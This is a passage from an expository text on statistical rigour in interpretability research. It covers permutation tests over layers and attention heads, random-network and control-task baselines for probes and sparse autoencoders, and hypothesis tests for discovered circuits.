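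In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the inflation on real labels. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, using about 800 examples for each of 11 tasks. They split the examples into three parts and scored the probe on each part using the layer that had done best on the other two. The best layer's ordinary score exceeded this held-out score by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

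These figures may slightly understate the inflation, because the probes used to select the layer had trained partly on the examples later used for the final score. Acharya and colleagues did not run a version that kept those examples fully separate. Their first analysis had probed every fourth layer, which gave deep models more candidates than shallow ones, so a search effect that grew with depth could have been mistaken for evidence that larger models encode more knowledge. Before measuring the inflation, they decided to restate their earlier results if it exceeded 0.03 and grew with depth, but it did neither.

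A rough calculation shows why the inflation is so small. With 800 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 1.4 points. If 29 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best layer's accuracy would be inflated by about two standard errors, or 2.9 points. But each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer reads, so neighbouring layers hold mostly the same numbers, and their probes tend to misclassify the same examples. These shared errors don't affect which layer scores highest. If the errors correlate at 0.9, only about a third of the noise (√0.1) affects the choice, and the inflation drops to 0.9 points. It drops further if a few layers are clearly better than the rest.

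The sample size matters as much as the correlation. With 100 examples, the same calculation gives an overstatement of 2.6 points for correlated layers and 8.1 for independent ones. A paper that reports the best layer from several hundred examples has therefore probably overstated its accuracy by about a point. This is harmless when the probe beats its baseline by 20 points, but it can account for all of a one-point margin.

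In these studies, the choice of baseline mattered far more than layer selection. Acharya and colleagues first compared their letter-counting probe with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, which was right 31% of the time. A predictor using only word length was right 44% of the time, because their sampling had made long words more likely to have high counts. This 13-point difference is about seven times the largest layer-selection effect they found.

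### A thousand heads and thirty groups

The search effect is much larger for heads in Robbani's study. Before the patching experiments, Robbani tested whether any of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads represents demographic groups as similar when their opinions are similar. For each head, Robbani computed the rank correlation between the distances separating every two groups in the head's output and the distances between those groups' survey answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of distances rank the pairs of groups in the same order.

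The max-statistic test also works here, with shuffled labels instead of flipped signs. Robbani randomly reassigned the survey answers to the groups, recomputed the correlation for all 1,024 heads, kept the highest, and repeated this 2,000 times. Across the six kinds of group, the best head's correlation on shuffled data averaged 0.21 to 0.32, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani also made held-out estimates by choosing the head on some of the prompt wordings, or on half of the groups, and scoring it on the rest.

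| Groups defined by | Correlation of best head | Held-out estimate | p-value, best of 1,024 heads | p-value, best of 32 layers when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | below 0.0005 | 0.27 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | below 0.0005 | 0.82 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | below 0.0005 | 0.21 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | below 0.0005 | 0.52 |
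| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.0155 | 0.12 |

The held-out correlations are 0.05 to 0.24 lower than the reported ones, and those for race and religion fall by up to half. This is partly because there are more candidates than in a search over layers, but mainly because the sample is small. Each correlation uses only 18 to 33 groups. The 33 groups defined by education and income give 528 distances, but a single unusual group affects 32 of them. The drop probably overstates the search effect somewhat, because the reported figures average over four prompt wordings, while some of the held-out ones use a single, noisier wording.

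A significant maximum also doesn't establish which head is best. When Robbani repeatedly split the groups defined by religion and party and chose the best head on one half, head 16 of layer 11 came first 87 times out of 200. For groups defined by race and religion, no head came first more than 22 times. For these groups, the p-value of 0.0155 is evidence that some head tracks the survey, but a different head would probably have come first in another sample of groups.

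Robbani noticed that head 16 of layer 11 kept appearing near the top of the lists and tested it alone on all six kinds of group. Robbani reports that it passed every time, even after Bonferroni's correction for 1,024 heads. That correction requires a p-value below 0.00005, which is too small to measure with 1,000 shuffles. For five kinds of group, the head's correlations range from 0.47 to 0.67, above every 95th percentile from the max-statistic test. For race and religion, its correlation is 0.33, below all of those percentiles, so Robbani's claim fails for that kind of group.

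### Shuffling the analyst's choices

A researcher also chooses how to score the heads and what cutoff counts as a high score. A permutation test can account for these choices if the researcher makes them again for every shuffle, in the same way as in the real analysis. Bektursun (2026) ran such a test in *Borrowed Geometry* on the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B.

Bektursun ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking used 95 English sentences and scored how strongly each head attends to earlier copies of the current word. The other came from tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits and adding binary numbers. For these, Bektursun attached a small trained interface to the frozen layers and removed one head at a time to see how much the errors increased. Four of the heads that mattered most on these tasks were also among the 38 with the highest copying scores. If the two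 rankings were unrelated, four given heads would all land in the top 38 with a probability of

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.0013.

Bektursun then shuffled the scores across the heads 10,000 times. In the most permissive version, a shuffle counted as a match if all four heads landed in the top 30, 38 or 50 on any of three scores. The p-value rose tenfold, to 0.0133. The top 50 includes the top 30 and the top 38, so allowing any of the three cut-offs is the same as using 50, which gives 0.0042. Allowing any of three separate scores raises that up to threefold, to 0.0126, close to the reported figure. When only the choice of score varies, Bektursun still reports 0.0013, which looks too low, since three separate tries at the 38 cut-off should give almost 0.004.

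The test also didn't account for the choice of heads. Five heads ranked first or second on at least one task, but Bektursun left one of them, which ranked only 114th for copying, out of the shuffles. Bektursun does report a probability of 0.006 that at least four of the five would reach the top 38 by chance. If we apply the same freedom of score and cut-off to all five heads, the p-value rises to about 0.05. The overlap may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a probability of one in 750 would suggest.

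### Shuffling within layers

*Borrowed Geometry* shuffled scores freely between layers, although the four heads all come from layers 26 and 27. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 38 top copying heads were in those two layers, which have 64 heads. Four heads picked at random from those layers would all be among the 38 about 12% of the time. With a test that shuffles across all six layers, a pattern that belongs to the layers would then look like a property of the individual heads.

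This can be fixed by shuffling scores only among heads in the same layer. Each layer then keeps its own set of scores, so differences between layers can't make the result significant. Bektursun did not rerun the test this way, but did look inside layer 26 on a different task, in which a simulated robot moves cubes. Among that layer's 32 heads, removing those with higher copying scores tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Bektursun therefore claims only that the two rankings agree across the six layers as a whole, not that copying scores predict which head in a layer matters.

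*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) shows how much the restriction can change the results. Retrieval heads attend to a fact buried in a long text when the model needs to repeat it. A head uses vectors called queries to decide where to attend, and Bayram tested whether the weights that form them differ in size between retrieval heads and other heads. The table gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, and the p-value from 10,000 shuffles within layers.

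| Model | Retrieval heads | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42 of 1,024 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47 of 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.9998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 of 784 | −0.49 | 0.0003 |

The difference in query weights between retrieval heads and other heads is almost the same in OLMo-2 and LLaMA-2. A test that treated the heads as independent would find LLaMA-2's difference about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 0.003. But shuffling the retrieval labels within layers often produced a difference as large, so LLaMA-2's retrieval heads seem to be in layers where most heads have large query weights. In OLMo-2, the retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads in the same layer.

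LLaMA-3.1's p-value of 0.9998 is as unusual as one of 0.0002, though Bayram treats the model as showing no effect. Nearly every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real data did. This is possible because shuffling within layers preserves the differences between layers, so the shuffled values need not centre on zero. LLaMA-3.1's retrieval heads are probably in layers with large query weights but have smaller weights than the other heads in those layers. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.15 for this model after removing each layer's average, which is consistent with this explanation. A two-sided test should measure how far the observed value is from the centre of the shuffled values, not from zero.

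Even a test that shuffles heads within layers can have too weak a null. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads that respond most when a user states a false belief with those that respond most to false statements on their own. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. Pandey shuffled heads within layers in eight models, and the overlap was significant at *p* < 0.0001 in all of them.

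But some heads respond strongly to almost any difference between prompts. When Pandey replaced one of the two tasks with one that didn't involve correctness, 5 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B were still shared. By the same kind of calculation as for the four copying heads, five or more would be shared by chance only about once in 500 tries, so even two tasks with little in common would pass a simple shuffle test. The evidence that the model handles false beliefs and false statements with the same heads is therefore the difference between 13 shared heads and 5. Comparing 13 with the one shared head expected by chance exaggerates that evidence.

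### When nearly every head passes

Correcting for multiple testing helps little when most of the candidates have real effects. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 94 of 96 heads survived the correction, so they had to be distinguished by effect size rather than significance. Even a very small effect becomes significant once the sample is large enough, as with the latents that responded only slightly to glasses.

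Robbani's search over heads comes close to this for two kinds of group. For age and party, and for education and income, between 84% and 92% of the 1,024 heads have a correlation above 0.3 with the survey distances. The best head easily passes the max-statistic test, but so many heads show the same pattern that finding the best one hardly helps to locate it in the network. For race and religion, only 5% of heads have a correlation above 0.3.

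One remedy is to change the null hypothesis from no effect to an effect below a minimum the researcher sets in advance. For the sign-flip test, this means subtracting the minimum from every entry in the table before flipping. Another is to compare each head with the other heads. Bektursun did this after training the robot controller on layer 26 alone. Removing head 28, one of the four from the earlier test, cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, but removing a head from that layer lowered the rate by 26 percentage points on average, and three other heads caused larger drops than head 28. A head picked at random would have ranked that high one time in eight.

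The size of the effect needs checking on new data as well. In that controller, removing head 28 did 3.2 times as much damage as removing a comparison head with a low copying score. Bektursun repeated the comparison on five training runs, including the original. Removing head 28 did more damage in all five, but the average ratio was 1.8, and the original run's 3.2 was the highest.

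## Probes and autoencoders on random networks and random directions

A probe can beat guessing even on a network with random weights, because the activations still depend on the words in the text, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. To measure what training added, researchers can rerun the analysis on such a network, or on an autoencoder with random directions, and compare the scores.

### Random labels for every word

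A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore also trained each probe on a *control task* with random answers. In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb. The probe has to memorise these tags word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural network probes, and more selective.

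Critics objected that the control task is a poor comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy on the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that queries a language model through a trained prompt instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 94.3% on the real tags and 74.5% on the random ones, which made it look like the least selective probe, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activations encode the word, so a high control score does not prove that the probe alone produced it.

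Selectivity also doesn't show whether the network learned anything. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But suppose the property is the sentiment of a review, and the control task randomly labels each review positive or negative. On new reviews the control accuracy will be about 50%, so any probe that clearly beats guessing is selective, including one trained on a network with random weights.

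A control is more informative if it preserves the patterns that could mislead the probe. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) use the activations at one position in a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will recover the right answer. Patching works more often for earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, much as Bayram shuffled heads only within layers. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

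### Rerunning the method on random networks

Méloux and colleagues keep the real labels and randomise the network instead. Their test has four steps.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Make *B* random networks with the same architecture, for example by redrawing all the weights.
3. Run the whole method again on each random network, including the training of a new probe, and record its score.
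4. Compute

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 networks. It would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), so this is the smallest possible p-value.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues applied the test separately to each layer, with 20 random networks. They first averaged the activations at each layer of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from Google, within each review in a sample of 1,000 film reviews. At every layer, linear probes on these averages predicted the review's sentiment better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap widened in the later layers.

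The second experiment again used BERT's activations, this time to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Here the middle layers beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag.

The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and only the layers above them were random, so the comparison tests what those layers add. The probe was scored by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains. The first version of the paper gives an *R*² of about 0.12 for the embeddings but then describes a decrease to 0.38 after the random layers. The November 2026 revision corrects the 0.12 to 0.45. Much of the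 information about location is therefore already in the embeddings, and random layers lose only some of it. The trained model's later layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The difference was still about 25 standard deviations, which suggests that the random networks' scores hardly varied.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is low enough for one layer chosen in advance, but Bonferroni's correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042, as does the first step of Holm's, so no layer could have passed either. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 could accept layers only if all 12 beat every random network. The revision uses 100 random networks, which lowers the minimum to about 0.01, still too high for Bonferroni. Reaching 0.0042 would take 239 random networks, and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents would need over 650,000 for any latent to be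 able to pass Bonferroni's correction.

Méloux and colleagues note that the test is valid for any number of random networks and that 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. The same holds for a search across layers if the researcher compares maxima, as in White's reality check. At each layer, the researcher would convert the scores of all 21 networks (the trained one and the 20 random ones) to standard deviations from their average, and would then keep each network's highest value across layers. If the trained network had the highest maximum, the p-value for the whole search would be 0.048.

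A layer that fails the test may still have learned something. If 2% of all possible random networks would match a layer, the chance that at least one of 20 matches it is about one in three, and the layer then fails. Conversely, 5% of layers with nothing to find would pass by luck, although Méloux and colleagues write that with fully random weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". Even a pass that isn't due to luck shows only that training improved the score. A network trained on any large body of text may predict sentiment better than a random one simply because it represents words better.

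### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. One version had the weights from before training began. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings.

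The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and gave them an *auto-interpretability score*. To compute the score, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. It then sees passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on those words. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a further control, the researchers kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

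The control suggests that random networks score so well because of latents for single tokens. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that token. An answer in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that these latents are the easiest to explain, because "fires on this token" is a simple and accurate description. The score measures how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires, so a latent for the word "the" can score as high as one for sarcasm.

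Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the randomised models. They claim that the average score doesn't reveal what more autoencoders find in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing more.

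The result depends on model size. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained model, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. One possible reason is the number of latents. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as its model had dimensions, which gives 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoders had enough latents to give every token its own.

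By contrast, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a set of tests for autoencoders, that autoencoders generally scored significantly higher on a trained Pythia-1B than on a random one. The exception was a test of how much a classifier's accuracy changes after removing latents. They warn that this score is misleading here because classifiers on the random network were less accurate to begin with.

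They also caution that most of their tests are meant to compare autoencoders on the same model. A trained network contains more information about professions or sentiment than a random one, so even a poor autoencoder has more of that information to work with. The higher scores therefore show that the tests can detect a difference between the two networks, but not that the autoencoder separated the trained network's information into the right features.

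### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three baselines that keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder.

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
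- The *frozen encoder* has random weights that largely determine when each latent fires, while the firing threshold and the decoder's directions are learned.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with ordinary autoencoders. The best baseline scored close to the ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). An editing test might replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about which language Parisians speak as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

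These figures come from different baselines, and choosing the best one for each test slightly favours the baselines. The table gives the scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 latents.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept from best latent | Concept from five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
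| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every task. The frozen decoder predicts concepts nearly as well but does badly at editing, where an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder edits well, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder has plenty of room to learn.

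Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below 10^−315 of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. With completely fixed directions, it was 0.56. Editing therefore seems to depend on learned directions, though a small amount of learning is enough.

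How well the best latent predicts a concept hardly depends on learned directions. The corresponding scores were 0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept. In the frozen-decoder version, the trained encoder probably helps too. If the best latent in a trained autoencoder identifies a concept with 72% accuracy, it is 22 points above guessing. Comparing it instead with the best latent from an autoencoder with random directions, which is a form of deflation, reduces the margin to 3 points.

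The 3-point gap is imprecise because the scores are averages over only three training runs. It is not statistically significant, but by the same kind of test the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 7 points. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 such comparisons for each measure across layers, models and baselines. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, in 21 for the best latent and in 20 for editing. Most of these tests therefore found a difference, although they describe the baselines as matching the trained autoencoders. Some of the remaining ties are uninformative because even the fully trained autoencoders did poorly. At layer 19 of Gemma, for example, they scored only 0.51 on editing, barely better than changing nothing.

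The baselines could also provide a p-value, with the formula that Méloux and colleagues use for random networks. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training 20 frozen ones would take about ten days.

Korznikov and colleagues directly tested whether autoencoders find the right directions by making artificial activations from known ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. When all directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered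 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

This test is harder than real activations in one respect, because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 160 in Gemma's 2,304. Still, it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. On Gemma, TopK's frozen versions came about as close to full training as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is specific to the artificial data. Alternatively, TopK may find better directions in Gemma without the standard scores reflecting it.

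### Explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity affects most of interpretability. They call a task *identifiable* if only one of the permitted explanations best answers the researcher's questions about the network. If several tie for best, the data can't determine which is true.

They illustrate this with a network that has two redundant pathways. Suppose it copies an input of 0 or 1 into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside it and checks whether the output still equals the input. The circuit containing only A and the one containing only B both pass perfectly. More data would not separate them, because neither score is due to luck. Both could also beat any number of random circuits, so correcting for the number of candidates would not help choose between them.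 A preference for simple explanations would not help either, because the two circuits are equally simple.

This ambiguity comes from the experiment, and a richer experiment can remove it. The researcher could set A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. Méloux and colleagues give this solution themselves and show that, when some explanation fits exactly, adding questions can never increase the number of exact fits. Researchers can run such experiments more easily than scientists who study brains, because they can intervene on any part of a neural network. But it is hard to know which interventions to try in a large network, because a second pathway may take over only in certain contexts.

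Many claims also don't need a unique explanation. The reality check tests whether some trading rule beats the benchmark, and its result can be correct even if ten rules are equally good. Similarly, a random-network test can show that training made sentiment easier to read from a layer, even if other layers represent it just as well. Méloux and colleagues call non-identifiability the common root of the field's false discoveries, but this doesn't fit their own sentiment experiment. The probe's accuracy there is well defined, and the mistake is to compare it with guessing instead of with the accuracy of a probe on a random network.

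Non-identifiability matters when a researcher claims to have found the only circuit or set of features behind a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits if no available intervention can distinguish between them. For the network with two pathways, the researcher would report that either pathway is enough.

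## Circuits tested against random circuits

Reporting a circuit means claiming that a small subgraph of a network performs a task and that the rest of the network contributes little. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced the first suite of statistical tests for such claims and applied it to six circuits from earlier research.

Two of the six circuits are correct by construction, because the compiler Tracr built their tiny transformers from short programs, one to reverse a list and one to compute the proportion of x's in a sequence. The other four come from trained models. The induction circuit and a circuit that fills in parameter names in Python docstrings are from small attention-only transformers. The circuits for indirect object identification and *greater-than* are from GPT-2 small. In the *greater-than* task, the model has to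 complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year after 1973.

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the signals that its components normally receive from the rest of the network. The replacements can be zeros or the signals from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, which keeps the form but removes the constraint. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues measure it by averaging the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's score on each prompt, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit.

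### Three strict tests

The *equivalence* test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. The null hypothesis is that this happens with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The *independence* test knocks out the circuit and runs what remains. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. Shi and colleagues test this by shuffling the model's scores across prompts.

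In both tests, a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, so passing is weak evidence when there are few prompts. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts and failed the equivalence test. With only 20 prompts, a circuit that outscored the model on five would have passed, with a p-value of 0.13. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the two tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the difference in scores, so a circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt fails.

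The *minimality* test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. To estimate how much removing an unneeded edge typically changes the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and record the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for each of the circuit's original edges is that, over 90% of the time, removing it changes the score more than removing an added edge does. If they reject the null for any edge, they consider that edge unnecessary and the circuit fails the test. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, which here makes the circuit more likely to pass because each null is harder to reject.

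| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts where the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass (scores identical) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

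The docstring circuit passed only one test, minimality, and that result is doubtful. An appendix to the paper lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal, which contradicts the main results. It also reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the added ones.

The two GPT-2 circuits fail minimality by a wide margin. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, they could discard about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and about 50% of the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

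### Two tests against random circuits

A circuit can fail all three strict tests and still capture much of what the model does. Shi and colleagues therefore added two tests that compare the circuit with random ones. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has enough edges.

The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than most random ones. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats a random circuit less than 90% of the time. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

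Beating random circuits that contain nearly the whole model is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 only about once in 200 tries, so most random circuits lack at least one edge the task needs.

The *partial necessity* test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that knocking out the discovered circuit does more damage at most 90% of the time. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For the two GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when signals from corrupted prompts replaced the originals,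 but not when zeros did. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that knockout damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

Later researchers adopted the sufficiency test, sometimes with too few draws. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lowers the share of random circuits that a circuit must beat from 90% to 80% and reports ten random draws. Even if a circuit beat all ten, the p-value would be 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Beating every draw is significant at 0.05 only if there are at least 14 draws.

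### The best of many against single draws

The random circuits do not correct for the search, because each of them is a single draw, while the published circuit is the result of a long selection. Suppose someone draws 100 random circuits, keeps the most faithful one, and tests it against 100 new random circuits of the same size. It fails only if at least five of the new circuits beat it, which means that the five best of all 200 must be among the new ones. The probability of that is

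(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.03.

The best of 100 random circuits would therefore pass the sufficiency test 97% of the time, compared with 60% for the best of 20 and 5% for a single random circuit. The test's literal conclusion would usually be correct, since the best of a large batch does beat more than 90% of random circuits. But the best of a large batch does so in any network, whether or not the network has a circuit for the task.

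Real searches are far more selective than this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the output moves from the full model's, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. For the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. There are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000, so a random sample gives almost no information about how good the best of them could be.

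Discovered circuits should therefore beat random ones easily, but random circuits are still useful as a baseline for interpreting scores. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on a normalised measure of faithfulness for two sets of exam questions, so a circuit that scores 0.3 there is only about 0.1 to 0.2 better than random.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, between the 20 edges that a discovery method ranked highest and the most damaging of 100 random sets of 20 edges drawn from ranks 21 to 200. No random set did as much damage as the top 20 in any model. This supports the ranking, since if it were meaningless, the top set would do more damage than all 100 random sets only about once in 101 tries. But the random sets still didn't come from a search of their own, and they exclude the top 20 edges.

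### Rerunning the search where there is nothing to find

A test that accounts for the search has to compare the best circuit with the best circuits from other searches. It would follow the same logic as White's reality check and the random-network test for probes.

1. Run the discovery algorithm on the trained model, fix the size of the circuit, and score the result on held-out prompts.
2. Create many null versions of the problem, in which the model has no mechanism for the task.
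3. Run the same algorithm on each, with the same number of prompts and the same circuit size. If the researcher tried several thresholds and kept the best, do that every time.
4. Calculate the p-value as in the random-network test, with null circuits in place of random networks.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran three circuit discovery algorithms on both trained networks and *reset networks*. They made the reset networks by permuting the weights within each layer, which destroys what the network has learned but keeps its activations at a similar scale. They scored circuits from both against the trained network's output, because a circuit that copied a reset network would only reproduce its errors. All three algorithms did much better on the trained network. But two of them also got considerably closer to that output on the reset one, especially when they replaced missing signals with zeros,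 so Conmy and colleagues consider those two more likely to find circuits that don't exist. They used the comparison to judge algorithms rather than to calculate a p-value for a circuit.

Another null baseline keeps the trained network but randomizes the correct answers. In the indirect object task, the researcher could toss a coin for each prompt to decide which name counts as correct, then search for a circuit that gives those answers. Such a circuit would perform at chance on new prompts, so the comparison has to use the prompts from the search. It therefore measures how much the search overfits those prompts, which testing on held-out prompts would also show.

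A large network contains so many subgraphs that one of them may perform a simple task by accident, and testing on held-out prompts can't rule this out because the subgraph would perform the task on those too. Choosing edges is a way of training a network, even if its weights are random. Running the same search on a reset network tests for this, but it is a weak control because a reset network has no learned abilities. A stricter control would be to search the trained network for a circuit that performs a consistent but arbitrary task, one the network would not be expected to have learned, similar to the control tasks for probes.

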